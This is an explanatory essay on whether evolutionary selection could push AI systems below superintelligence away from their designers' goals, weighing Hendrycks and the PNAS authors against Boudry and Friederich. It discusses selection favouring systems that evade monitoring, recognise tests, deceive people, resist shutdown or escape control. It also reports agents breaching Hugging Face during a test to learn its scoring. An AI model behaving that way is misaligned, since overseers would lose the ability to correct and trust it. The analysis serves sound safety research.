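# Goal divergence under selection in AI systems short of superintelligence

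## What selection is and how it can apply to AI systems

Selection is the process by which some variants in a population leave more copies than others because of their traits. Biologists developed the idea to explain living things, but it applies to anything that is copied with variation, including AI systems. Developers release many versions of a model, build on the ones that perform well and drop the rest. After enough rounds, the systems in use may behave in ways none of their designers intended. In *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in PNAS, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use "evolvable AI" to mean systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They think such systems may soon emerge from current trends.

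The debate over that warning is about whether selection can move AI systems away from the goals their designers intended, and whether such systems must be superintelligent to be dangerous. Someone could accept that selection can change goals in this way and still expect nothing worse than a nuisance until superintelligence arrives, or think that systems of limited intelligence might do great damage but doubt that selection will produce any that do.

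### The conditions for selection

The usual statement of when selection operates comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

- **Variation.** Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- **Differential fitness.** Individuals of different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
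- **Heredity.** Parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to future generations.

As long as these conditions hold, the population will evolve. Lewontin pointed out that they require little. Any mechanism of inheritance will do, including culture, and resources need not be scarce. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still becomes the larger share of the population.

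Selection can occur even without organisms. Lewontin described test-tube experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues mixed RNA strands with the building blocks of RNA and an enzyme that copies it. When the mixture contained a substance that interferes with copying, the ordinary strand doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. A trait that makes no difference in one environment can therefore determine which variants spread in another.

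Few people in this debate deny that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions. In *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical critique of the evolutionary argument for AI risk, Boudry and Friederich grant that it can, but they object that the conditions are minimal and that a process can meet them while being only marginally Darwinian.

### What AI systems pass on

The most obvious material a model can inherit is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, or train it further on a narrower task, so the new model starts from its parent's weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) represents repeated fine-tuning as a family tree, with an original pretrained model at the root and exactly one parent for every later model. Such a family is a lineage, a set of systems in which later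 members inherit from earlier ones through copying.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) looked for signs of heredity among two million models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than random pairs did, and the resemblance between relatives weakened as more generations separated them. The comparison used the models' metadata files and the text of their descriptions, which people can copy by hand, so it is only indirect evidence that models inherit behaviour. Developers also merge models, so a model can have several parents.

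An AI system's copies can inherit more than its weights. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter responding to the PNAS paper, also count prompts (the standing instructions an agent works from), memories, adapters (small add-on sets of weights), tools and code. Two agents with identical weights can therefore be different variants, meaning versions that differ in something their copies inherit. New variants arise when a person or a program rewrites a prompt, fine-tunes or merges a model, or adds a tool. Rana and Singh cite an agent that revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run.

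*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses a still broader sense of heredity. It argues that a new model trained from scratch still inherits from its predecessors, because its developers reuse successful architectures, datasets and training environments. It also counts imitation of a rival's product as inheritance. This is a legitimate reading of the theory, which requires only some similarity between one generation and the next. But a broader sense of heredity makes the condition easier to meet, so we learn less from the fact that AI meets it.

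AI systems can be copied without copying themselves. A company copies a model when it installs it on more servers, and a developer copies an old prompt or code base when starting a new product from it. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, passes on behaviour but not weights. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, treat both deployment and distillation as replication, and stress that neither requires any intention to reproduce. In their mathematical model, an individual is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment.

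### Aim, proxy and fitness

The aim, the proxy and fitness are easy to confuse. The aim is what the designers want a system to do. The proxy is a measurable stand-in for the aim, such as a test score. Fitness is the number of copies a variant leaves, regardless of what anyone wanted or measured.

Suppose a company wants an assistant that writes reliable software. Reliability takes years to observe, so the company scores each version on a proxy, the share of automated tests its code passes. One version writes the most reliable code and so best serves the company's aim. A second gets the highest score, partly by recognising the tests. A third is slightly worse than the best on both reliability and score, but it costs a tenth as much to run. Customers install it most widely, so it has the highest fitness.

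Hendrycks makes the related point that being useful helps a product spread, but so does merely appearing useful. Rare failures widen the gap between how useful a system appears and how useful it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people who breed complex AI systems will inevitably judge them by outward behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophes. For example, if a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks on average, a trial of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding no such failure.

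Aim, proxy and fitness need not diverge. How much they do depends a good deal on who controls copying. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria and decide which systems get copied, while in "ecosystem" scenarios, systems copy themselves in an open environment without anyone deciding which ones get copied.

Goal divergence is a shift in what a system or population reliably brings about, away from what its designers intended. The definition concerns only behaviour. If a line of assistants is built to answer questions, but its later members reliably keep users talking for as long as possible, the line has diverged, whether or not anything inside the models represents long conversations as a goal.

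Biologists call something "selfish" if it promotes its own copying at others' expense, and the word implies nothing about motive. Hendrycks's example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. The fluke does this without any ill will toward the ant, and an AI system could be selfish in the same way.

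### How a population shifts

A short formula, part of what biologists call the Price equation, gives the effect of selection on a population:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the value of a trait in each individual, w is the individual's fitness, and a bar marks an average over the population. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures how far fitness and the trait rise and fall together. The equation means that selection changes the average value of a trait by the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by average fitness. *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970) gave the original equation in different notation, applying a general mathematical treatment of selection to genetics.

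Suppose a variant makes up 1% of a population of AI systems and leaves 10% more copies per round than the others do. If z is 1 for systems of this variant and 0 for the rest, the average of z is the variant's share. If the others have a fitness of 1, the variant has a fitness of 1.1. The covariance between fitness and z is then 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.00099, and average fitness is 1.001. Dividing the covariance by average fitness gives a rise of about 0.001, so the variant goes from 1% to roughly 1.1% of the population in one round.

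This small advantage compounds, because each round multiplies the ratio of the variant to everything else by 1.1. The ratio starts at 1 to 99 and reaches 1 to 1 after about 48 rounds (ln 99 / ln 1.1). The variant holds about 9% of the population after 24 rounds, half after 48 and 91% after 72. Larger advantages spread a variant much faster. Lewontin gives the example of evening primrose pollen, where one gene has a 2.7 to 1 advantage over its rival, enough to make the rival ten times rarer in 2.3 generations if nothing opposes it.

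In this example, the typical behaviour of the population has changed because the number of systems of each kind has changed. Each system still behaves as it did before, and every copy behaves exactly as its original did, so testing the same systems each month would reveal nothing new.

How long the example's 48 rounds take depends on what counts as a round. Lo and Zhao put a cycle of training and deployment at roughly three months to a year, so 48 rounds would take 12 to 48 years. If a round is an hourly update in which agents copy each other's prompts, 48 rounds take two days. Hendrycks is right that the number of generations matters more than calendar time, but because generations differ so much in length, no single speed of evolution applies to AI as a whole.

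The formula does not imply a bad outcome. If customers and regulators favour honest systems strongly enough that those systems are copied more, the covariance between honesty and copying is positive and honesty spreads. The formula also omits the second term of the full Price equation, which accounts for differences between copies and their originals. That term could be large for AI because engineers alter systems between generations. Suppose retraining removes the unwanted trait from one new copy in ten. A hundred systems with the trait then leave 110 copies, of which only 99 still have it, while a hundred systems without it leave 100. The trait declines despite its 10% advantage in copying. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether engineers know which trait to look for.

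### Sub-superhuman systems and loss of control

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every domain. A sub-superhuman system falls short of that overall, though it may outperform every human at particular tasks. This qualification matters because AI systems in 2026 surpass human specialists in parts of mathematics but lag behind people elsewhere. A system that proves theorems no mathematician could, but can't reliably run a small shop, is sub-superhuman.

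Running many copies of an AI system together makes it harder to judge whether the system is superintelligent. Lo and Zhao mention OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. Whether a group of that size is superintelligent depends on what the agents can do together, which can't be determined from the skill of one copy alone.

Both sides of the earlier debate tended to tie the danger to superior intelligence. Hendrycks warned that humanity could lose control of its future if selfish agents came to exceed human intelligence. Boudry and Friederich conceded that superintelligent systems would be a grave danger if they went "feral", meaning that they reproduced without human supervision. Müller and colleagues do not make superintelligence a condition. They write that evolvable AI "might pose risks long before it would evolve to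 that point", in a passage Boudry quotes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). *Robot Evolution*, a paper on the ethics of letting physical robots evolve, had made a similar argument that robots with the intelligence of animals could do significant harm, especially if they cooperated as ants and wasps do. That is plausible for machines with bodies, but software would have to do harm by other means.

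Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems whose behaviour harms them. An owner who switches off a trading program after it loses a fortune in an afternoon is still in control, despite the harm. People also remain in control of a system that acts autonomously, so long as somebody could step in.

Hendrycks imagines people losing control gradually. Companies stop checking the work of AI systems after months without a mistake, then give them bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. The systems become embedded in power grids and financial networks, where they are hard to switch off, and eventually they run the projects that build their successors. No single day in this story marks the loss of control, and the definition is unclear in borderline cases. If people could stop a harmful system only by shutting down the electricity supply, they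 would technically have control, but probably not in a useful sense.

### Early versions of the idea

People have applied Darwin's theory to machines almost since he published it. In June 1863 the English novelist Samuel Butler, writing as Cellarius, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler proposed that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. He expected machines to become supreme but to treat people mostly kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because machines would always need human help to reproduce. He still ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed. In *Artificial Life*, Farmer and Belin (1991) predicted that within fifty to a hundred years, organisms designed by humans would reproduce and evolve away from their original form. They expected people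 to edit the organisms' "genomes" at first, mostly for commercial purposes, and the organisms to take over the editing as they grew more intelligent. They noted that the computer viruses of their day evolved mainly through human programmers, since random changes to the code almost always broke it. They were most afraid of self-reproducing weapons, which people might be unable to dismantle even after agreeing to do so.

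## The case that selection will turn AI systems against human interests

The evolutionary argument for AI risk has two main versions. Hendrycks's 2023 version starts from competition among companies and armed forces and ends with humans losing control once AI exceeds human intelligence. The April 2026 version by Müller and colleagues starts from what biologists know about parasites, pests and farm animals, and does not require AI to exceed human intelligence.

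### Competition among developers

Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may come to dominate AI development. The second claim is less obvious, since people build AI systems and could presumably build unselfish ones. Hendrycks agrees that a single developer might do so. In one imagined future, a trustworthy laboratory discovers how to make human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody builds a rival, so its researchers decide what nearly every system is like. Hendrycks thinks this highly improbable. With many developers, companies and governments adopt whichever systems help them beat their rivals, and anyone who insists on a safer but less effective system falls behind. Some developers may still build unselfish systems, but these would make up a shrinking share of the systems in use.

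Hendrycks compares a company that tells its agents never to break the law with one that tells its agents not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents can do everything the first company's can, plus some profitable things that are illegal. They may rarely break the law, but they have an advantage whenever breaking it is profitable. That advantage disappears if regulators catch most offences and the fines exceed the profits.

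By a similar argument, selection favours systems that are hard to switch off, even if nobody designs them to resist shutdown. Operators can easily shut down a self-contained system, but they hesitate to shut down one that has become part of their daily work, so that system is more likely to be around for someone to copy next year. This is the best supported of the traits Hendrycks expects selection to favour, because it requires only that some systems last longer than others. Hendrycks argues that deception and the pursuit of power would also help a system spread, but only if the people choosing systems fail to notice or don't mind.

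Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess by playing against itself, and its decisions are much harder to explain. Developers of language models discovered some of the models' abilities only after release. At each step, developers gave up some understanding of their systems in return for performance. This history supports the claim that competition can override a property that makes systems safer. It is weaker evidence that competition produces selfishness, since AlphaZero is opaque but harmless.

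Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly enough that a system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless often counts. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, also includes systems that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AI, because this reduces human control. Selection clearly can favour systems that are selfish in this sense, but the definition also covers a combine harvester. The alarming conclusion requires selection specifically for deception and power-seeking, and Hendrycks mostly offers reasons to expect such selection.

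### Why kinship and reciprocity may not protect people

Selection has also produced much cooperation. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry members of their group, and worker ants spend their lives feeding a colony without having offspring. Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms biologists use to explain such behaviour and argues that they are unlikely to protect people from AI.

One mechanism is kin selection, in which a gene spreads by causing its carriers to help relatives who probably carry it too. Biologists summarise the condition in Hamilton's rule:

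rb > c

Here r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so a gene for helping a sibling spreads if the sibling gains more than two offspring for each one the helper gives up. Relatedness between a person and an AI system is effectively zero, so no benefit to the person is large enough for kin selection to favor helping. Between two copies of the same model it is close to 1, so kin selection favors helping whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Kin selection could therefore make AI systems cooperate with each other at people's expense.

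Group selection has the same drawback. Cooperative groups can outcompete uncooperative ones, but chimpanzees that help their own troop are vicious towards other troops. Hendrycks expects groups of only AI systems to do better than groups that also include people, unless the people contribute something.

Reciprocity means helping others who are likely to return the favour, and it lasts only while both sides have something to offer. Hendrycks accepts that it might work between people and systems of about human ability, but expects it to fail once AI is far more capable, much as people rarely cooperate with ravens. So by Hendrycks's reasoning, reciprocity could still restrain systems that are not superhuman.

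In response to the hope that more intelligent systems will be more moral, Hendrycks argues that greater intelligence would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and the systems act on them. For example, a system might reason its way to utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the total pleasure of all sentient beings, and conclude that the space and energy people use would be better used by happier machines.

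The biology in these arguments is mostly standard. Selection in the wild does not give one species a trait purely for another's benefit, but selection can do this when the second species controls the first's breeding. Dairy cows produce far more milk than their calves need because farmers breed from the cows that produce the most. We can't determine from evolutionary theory whether people will have this kind of control over the selection of AI systems.

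Hendrycks's argument introduces superior intelligence at its last step, from selfish systems to a loss of control. A highly intelligent agent could anticipate and counteract attempts to contain it. It could also think much faster than people. At a million times human speed, it could do the equivalent of 11 days of human thinking in one second. But other parts of the argument don't need superior intelligence. For example, if a hospital can't function without its scheduling system, that system is hard to switch off regardless of how intelligent it is.

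### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist who wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution* with John Maynard Smith. According to *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, an account of their paper in The Brighter Side of News, they think the important threshold may be the point at which AI can keep evolving greater complexity. They add that an organism doesn't have to be clever to manipulate a cleverer one, as the rabies virus manipulates mammals.

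Researchers already breed software as in the breeder scenario, with people in charge of selection. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, two systems for improving prompts, generate variations on a prompt, test them and build on those that score best. AutoML-Zero did something similar with short programs made from basic mathematical operations, and it rediscovered some of the core ideas of machine learning. The same methods can also find prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The authors consider the breeder scenario less likely than the ecosystem scenario to end in catastrophe.

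In the ecosystem scenario, a variant does well if it persists and spreads, whether by being useful, taking computing power from others or evading restrictions. Müller and colleagues claim that selfish replication in such settings "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation", even in very simple systems.

Copying uses time and memory, so a program that gets its neighbour to do part of the work can make more copies of itself. As these parasites become common, programs that resist them gain an advantage, and so do parasites that overcome the resistance. None of this requires foresight. Parasites of this kind appeared in Tierra, an early digital world of self-copying programs.

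Cheating and parasitism are well established in biology, but the claim that selection would also lead AI systems to deceive and manipulate people is more speculative. A simple organism can deceive by giving off a false signal, but a program that hides its copying from a team of engineers needs much more elaborate deception. Language models can deceive people in this way, but they learned to do it from human text and training, so they aren't an example of deception evolving from selfish replication. Selfish replicators have also repeatedly ended up cooperating, which is how biologists explain the origin of multicellular bodies and insect colonies. That is not very reassuring, since AI systems might cooperate only with each other.

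The authors argue that selection would lead AI systems to harm people even without hostility. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI systems and people depend on the same resources, so a system that copies itself efficiently will sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive. The authors cite cyanobacteria as a precedent. Photosynthesis by these microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier forms of life.

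No population can grow forever, but AI systems might reach their limit early. Cyanobacteria needed only sunlight, water and a few nutrients, whereas AI systems need chips and electricity, which people make and can withhold. The paper acknowledges that people still provide all the maintenance AI systems need. "Sooner or later" could therefore mean after AI systems can run their own factories and power stations, or can reliably get people to do it for them.

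The breeder scenario could also turn into the ecosystem scenario. Müller and colleagues describe one route in their July reply to Boudry. A system that deceives people gains leverage over them, which can help it acquire further abilities, including the ability to copy itself with inherited variation. Another route is through open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and release again. Each developer chooses which models to build on, but nobody controls the overall result, so this case doesn't fit neatly into either scenario. Rana and Singh find the distinction between the two scenarios useful but think it will be hard to base regulation on it until someone translates it into measurable thresholds.

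### Imperfect control favours escape

The first of the paper's two main arguments is that any attempt to control reproduction, unless the control is perfect, will select most strongly for traits that enable escape from it. The paper's examples are bacteria and pests that become resistant to antibiotics and pesticides, respectively.

To see why the effect can be so strong, suppose monitoring software deletes unauthorised copies of AI systems, and a variant appears that the software detects half as often as the others.

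| Ordinary copies deleted | Ordinary copies left per 100 | Variant copies left per 100 | Variant's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 75 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 90% | 10 | 55 | 5.5 to 1 |
| 99% | 1 | 50.5 | 50.5 to 1 |

The more effective monitoring is against ordinary systems, the more a variant gains by evading it. A variant that is 10% better at attracting customers has a much smaller advantage, 1.1 to 1.

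However, control can be imperfect and still work. Suppose each system makes an average of 1.5 copies per round and then stops running. With 99% monitoring, the variant leaves about 0.76 surviving copies per system, so it dies out too, but more slowly than the others. A second change could arise before the last copies disappear and make detection even harder, which is much more likely with a billion systems than with a hundred. Imperfect control does favour evasion, but it doesn't follow that any imperfection will eventually defeat control.

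Testing can have a similar effect even when no system copies itself. A developer who discards every version that misbehaves in a test will still keep any that misbehave only in situations the test doesn't cover. If the developer repeats this for many generations with the same test, and some versions pass by recognising it, the ability to recognise the test can spread.

Drug and pesticide resistance show that selection can favor variants that evade human control. Applying this principle to AI assumes that variants differ in how well they evade control, that their copies inherit the difference, and that the people in charge don't change their methods faster than the systems adapt. The last assumption may be less likely to hold for AI, because a developer can write a new test in an afternoon, while a hospital may have only a few antibiotics to choose from.

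### Breeding for intelligence

The second main argument is meant to explain why people have bred animals safely for thousands of years but might not be able to do the same with AI. A figure in the PNAS paper, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reproduces, contrasts the two cases. Farmers have selected animals and plants for traits that don't affect human control over their reproduction. Breeding cows to give more milk, for example, doesn't make them better at escaping. AI developers will probably select for cognitive capacity, which the figure represents with benchmark scores. Greater cognitive capacity makes a system better at deceiving people and escaping, so selecting for it would undermine developers' control.

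Breeders who select for one trait also shift any inherited traits correlated with it. If the correlation between AI systems' benchmark scores and controllability is −0.2, selection that raises the average score by one standard deviation lowers average controllability by about 0.2 standard deviations, assuming a linear relationship and faithful copying. That would be hard to notice in a single generation. If the correlation stayed the same for ten such generations, average controllability would fall by two standard deviations, leaving the average system less controllable than about 98% of the original population. If the correlation were zero, as the paper assumes for milk and escape, controllability wouldn't change.

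The argument therefore depends on the correlation being negative, and we can't learn from biology whether it is. One reason to expect a negative correlation is the trade-off between usefulness and controllability that Müller and colleagues refer to in their reply. For example, an agent that asks permission before every payment is easier to control than one that doesn't, but it is also slower and more annoying. On the other hand, a more capable system may understand its instructions better and make fewer dangerous mistakes. The correlation could also be positive at first and turn negative once systems become capable enough to get round their supervisors.

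The comparison with farm animals is also less exact than the figure suggests. According to The Brighter Side of News, farmers have bred for calmer temperaments, among other traits, and a calm bull is easier to control than an aggressive one. So farmers did select for controllability to some extent, and developers might do the same. But developers can't rely on a large intelligence gap like the one between a farmer and a bull, because selecting AI systems for cognitive capacity narrows the gap. I think this is the most important point in the argument, and it holds even if the correlation within any one generation is weak.

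### Why AI evolution could be fast

Müller and colleagues expect AI to evolve much faster than living things, partly because its generations are short. They also point to three differences in where variation comes from and how it passes between systems.

**Inheritance of what a system learns.** If an agent discovers a shortcut and saves it to memory, every later copy of that memory includes the shortcut, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles their parent built up at work. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed it occurred in organisms.

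**Designed variation.** Genetic mutations are random with respect to what an organism needs, and many are harmful. *The evolution of AI* (Open Forum, 2026) argues that a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find and incorporate suitable code.

**Exchange between lineages.** Bacteria can acquire resistance genes from quite different bacteria instead of evolving them through mutation. Similarly, AI lineages can exchange code and adapters, and developers can merge whole models. If one lineage has become good at finding computing power and another at avoiding detection, a merged model might have both abilities.

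Developers already use all of these in some form, but the claim that they will speed up evolution towards selfish traits is speculative. For now, people mostly decide which changes to keep, and they can use the same tools to spread a safety fix quickly. Faster variation also doesn't guarantee faster adaptation. If a system can generate a thousand new strategies for avoiding detection in a minute, but it takes a month to find out which work, selection can act on the results only once a month.

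### How far the authors think it could go

The PNAS paper's largest claim is that evolvable AI could bring about a new major transition in evolution. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith used this term for the rare occasions when life changed how it stores information or when separate individuals combined into a larger one, as when multicellular organisms arose. Open Forum counts only seven or eight in nearly four billion years. The PNAS paper identifies early signs of another in the growing complexity of AI, in new forms of heredity such as model merging, and in teams of agents that work as a unit. Szathmáry warns in the institute's press release that evolvable AI might "replace or at least dominate humans".

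The evidence for this is thin. Open Forum's article points out that similar changes happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so such changes don't yet show that a major transition is under way. Müller and colleagues themselves say that AI lacks self-maintenance and that its evolution is not yet open-ended, partly because developers restrict how they deploy it.

The reply to Boudry argues that governments should act despite the uncertainty. It cites the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. But it goes further than the declaration, arguing that because the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society, it is unacceptable to plan for anything less than the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. This drops the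 condition that measures be cost-effective, without which the principle could justify almost any restriction on AI. Requiring a person's approval before a system copies itself might well meet that condition.

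## The case that human breeders will keep AI systems docile

The main case against the evolutionary warning rests on the fact that people still decide which AI systems to build, copy and release. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich made this case in Philosophical Studies, in response to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they think we can infer little from this about what the systems will be like. Wolves and cocker spaniels both evolved through variation, heredity and unequal reproduction, but people chose which spaniels had puppies.

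Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". AI development meets the minimal definition, which covers dog breeding as well as life in the wild. But the evidence that selection produces selfish creatures comes from the wild, where there are no breeders. Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't matter to the theory, but argue that it greatly affects which traits spread.

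### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich develop this point using an idea from Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology. A "Darwinian space" has one dimension for each property that affects how a population evolves. Populations in one corner are paradigm cases, which can evolve complex new structures. Marginal cases lie elsewhere and may meet Lewontin's conditions without evolving much. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, lists five dimensions: how faithfully offspring resemble their parents, how much variation there is, how strongly individuals compete, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how much success depends on an individual's own characteristics.

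A low value on just one dimension can prevent adaptation, as Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues explain in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2011), a set of reviews of Godfrey-Smith's book. If copying is too unfaithful, errors destroy adaptations faster than selection can build them. If success is mostly luck, the population drifts at random. If small changes in traits cause large, erratic changes in fitness, the population gets stuck on poor designs because no series of small improvements leads to a better one.

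Godfrey-Smith called the list "obviously incomplete". Boudry and Friederich add exchange between lineages and, most importantly, the foresight of whoever does the selecting. Their argument puts AI development roughly here:

| Dimension | Evolution in the wild | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of copying | High, with rare random errors | Near-perfect for files, with mostly deliberate changes |
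| Size of steps | Mostly small | Often large, including designs from scratch |
| Exchange between lineages | Common in bacteria, rarer in animals | Constant, through shared code and imitation |
| Foresight of the selector | None | Considerable but imperfect |

These positions are rough. O'Connor points out that a single fidelity score can hide differences between traits. For example, a fine-tuned model might keep all of its parent's knowledge of chemistry but lose its politeness.

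AI development is clearly some way from a paradigm case of Darwinian evolution, but that doesn't make it safe. The PNAS paper lists designed changes and exchange between lineages among its reasons for expecting AI to evolve quickly. Boudry and Friederich treat the same facts as reasons to doubt that Darwinian selection will shape AI. Both could be right. When bacteria swap genes, for example, it tangles their family tree but also helps them adapt.

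Large steps don't necessarily stop selection from working either. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models programs that design their own successors, which may have little in common with their parents. People control fitness by deciding how much computing power to give each program's descendants. Fitness need not rise in this model, since a program might design worse and worse successors forever. But if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself, fitness converges on the highest value that any reachable program has. So any reassurance in the argument has to come from foresight.

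### Domestication

Biologists usually count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems fully domesticated so far. People decided what to build and release, and GPT-5 did not emerge from competition among varied copies that GPT-4 had made of itself and spread across the internet.

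People can also stay in charge when systems modify themselves. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code, which the PNAS paper describes as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies in the 2026 essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that an agent's chance of producing offspring depends largely on its scores on two sets of coding problems that people chose.

Selection by people can remove traits that selection in the wild tends to favour. Dog owners often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding, and many breeds are docile as a result. Boudry and Friederich likewise expect developers to weed out AI systems that show signs of deceit or of seeking power.

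But a domesticated AI system isn't necessarily safe. Boudry and Friederich point out that people also bred fighting dogs, and that an AI weapon would be domesticated if an army chose which versions to copy. So the argument implies that AI systems will have the traits their breeders select for, and that they will be docile only where breeders want docility and can recognise it.

Control over reproduction can also fail. Godfrey-Smith uses "de-Darwinizing" for a population's movement away from the paradigm case of Darwinian evolution, and Dennett and colleagues give the example of cells in an animal's body. Their single-celled ancestors competed with each other, but the long-term prospects of a cell in a body depend less on merit than on location, mostly on whether it belongs to the line that produces eggs or sperm. Cancer cells have gone back to competing. Boudry and Friederich think people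 have partly de-Darwinized livestock and technology, and that control could break down too.

Breeding can also have unwanted results without producing anything selfish. The PNAS paper asks who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicant. Boudry thinks this is like saying that poodle genes manipulate us into liking fluffy dogs, and blames the harm from addictive products on the people who profit from them. That explanation fits a tobacco company that wants its customers to be addicted, but not a company that wants its assistant to give honest advice, selects for customer satisfaction and gets flattery. Boudry says the pressure on current systems to be helpful is strong enough to make them sycophantic, which is already a form of goal divergence if their designers wanted candour.

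### Competition and safety

Hendrycks argues that competition leaves developers little freedom to choose safe systems. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition rewards whatever customers, regulators and courts reward, and that some dangerous technologies have become safer in competitive markets. Their first example is aviation, which became much safer while companies competed for passengers, thanks to better physics and engineering, regulation, and customers who cared about safety. Neglecting safety could be expensive. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

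Passengers do not want their plane to crash, so they tend to reward safety. Crashes are also sudden and public, and investigators can usually find the cause. AI products can differ on both counts. A firm might profit from an agent that breaks the law undetected, while the people harmed never learn the cause. Aviation is therefore good evidence that competition can punish products that visibly harm their own users, but much weaker evidence that it can punish products that harm other people.

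The second example is nuclear energy, which became one of the safest sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although critics had predicted that competition between providers would erode safety standards. Some analysts now think its safety regulations are excessive. This suggests that strict regulation can overcome commercial pressure, but it is weaker evidence about what competition would do under weak regulation, the situation that worries Hendrycks most.

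Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two reasons why AI may be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors. Reactors fail in specific, well-understood ways, such as loss of coolant, so regulators know what to look for. AI has countless uses and could cause harm in as many ways. Engineers also understand how reactors work, but even an AI system's developers don't understand much of what happens inside it.

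They answer the first problem by arguing that a wide range of uses will bring a wide range of tests and rules, all designed by people with some foresight. This makes it less likely that every selection pressure will favour selfishness, though it doesn't guarantee that the tests will cover the most dangerous behaviour. They answer the second by arguing that people can guide selection without understanding its mechanism. For most of history, plant breeders knew nothing about the molecular basis of heredity, and their crops sometimes turned poisonous, as some varieties of potato did. The potatoes seem to me to support the other side better, since a dangerous trait that nobody wanted appeared even though people were controlling reproduction.

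### Chess engines and general agents

Boudry uses chess engines to counter the PNAS paper's argument that breeding AI for cognitive capacity undermines control. Programmers have selected the engines for strength for decades, and they now far surpass the best grandmasters but are no harder to control. Boudry thinks a desire for dominance doesn't come with cognitive capacity. In his view, somebody has to program it, or it has to arise through thousands of generations of blind selection.

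The example of chess engines disproves the broad claim that selecting for any kind of cognitive capacity erodes control, but it is much weaker evidence about general agents. A chess engine chooses moves. It can't read its test results, persuade its programmers or copy its own files, so getting better at chess gives it no new way to escape control.

Boudry and Friederich made a similar distinction in their earlier paper. They write that a chess program has no conception of what it is, how people trained it or how it affects the world, and so lacks "situational awareness". They add that many people expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that have it, because such systems would be more powerful. Chess engines are therefore a poor guide to the systems that Boudry and Friederich think may be coming.

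Some general agents can already interfere with how people evaluate them, which a chess engine can't do however well it plays. In July 2026, for example, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked. The incident doesn't show that selection had made the agents less controllable than their predecessors.

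Testing whether breeding for general ability erodes control requires comparing successive generations of general agents. Boudry cites one such comparison, Will Rinehart's observation that newer models score better on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This evidence is more relevant than chess and counts in favour of domestication, but how much it counts depends on how much of a system's behaviour the tests can reveal.

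### Judging by outward behaviour

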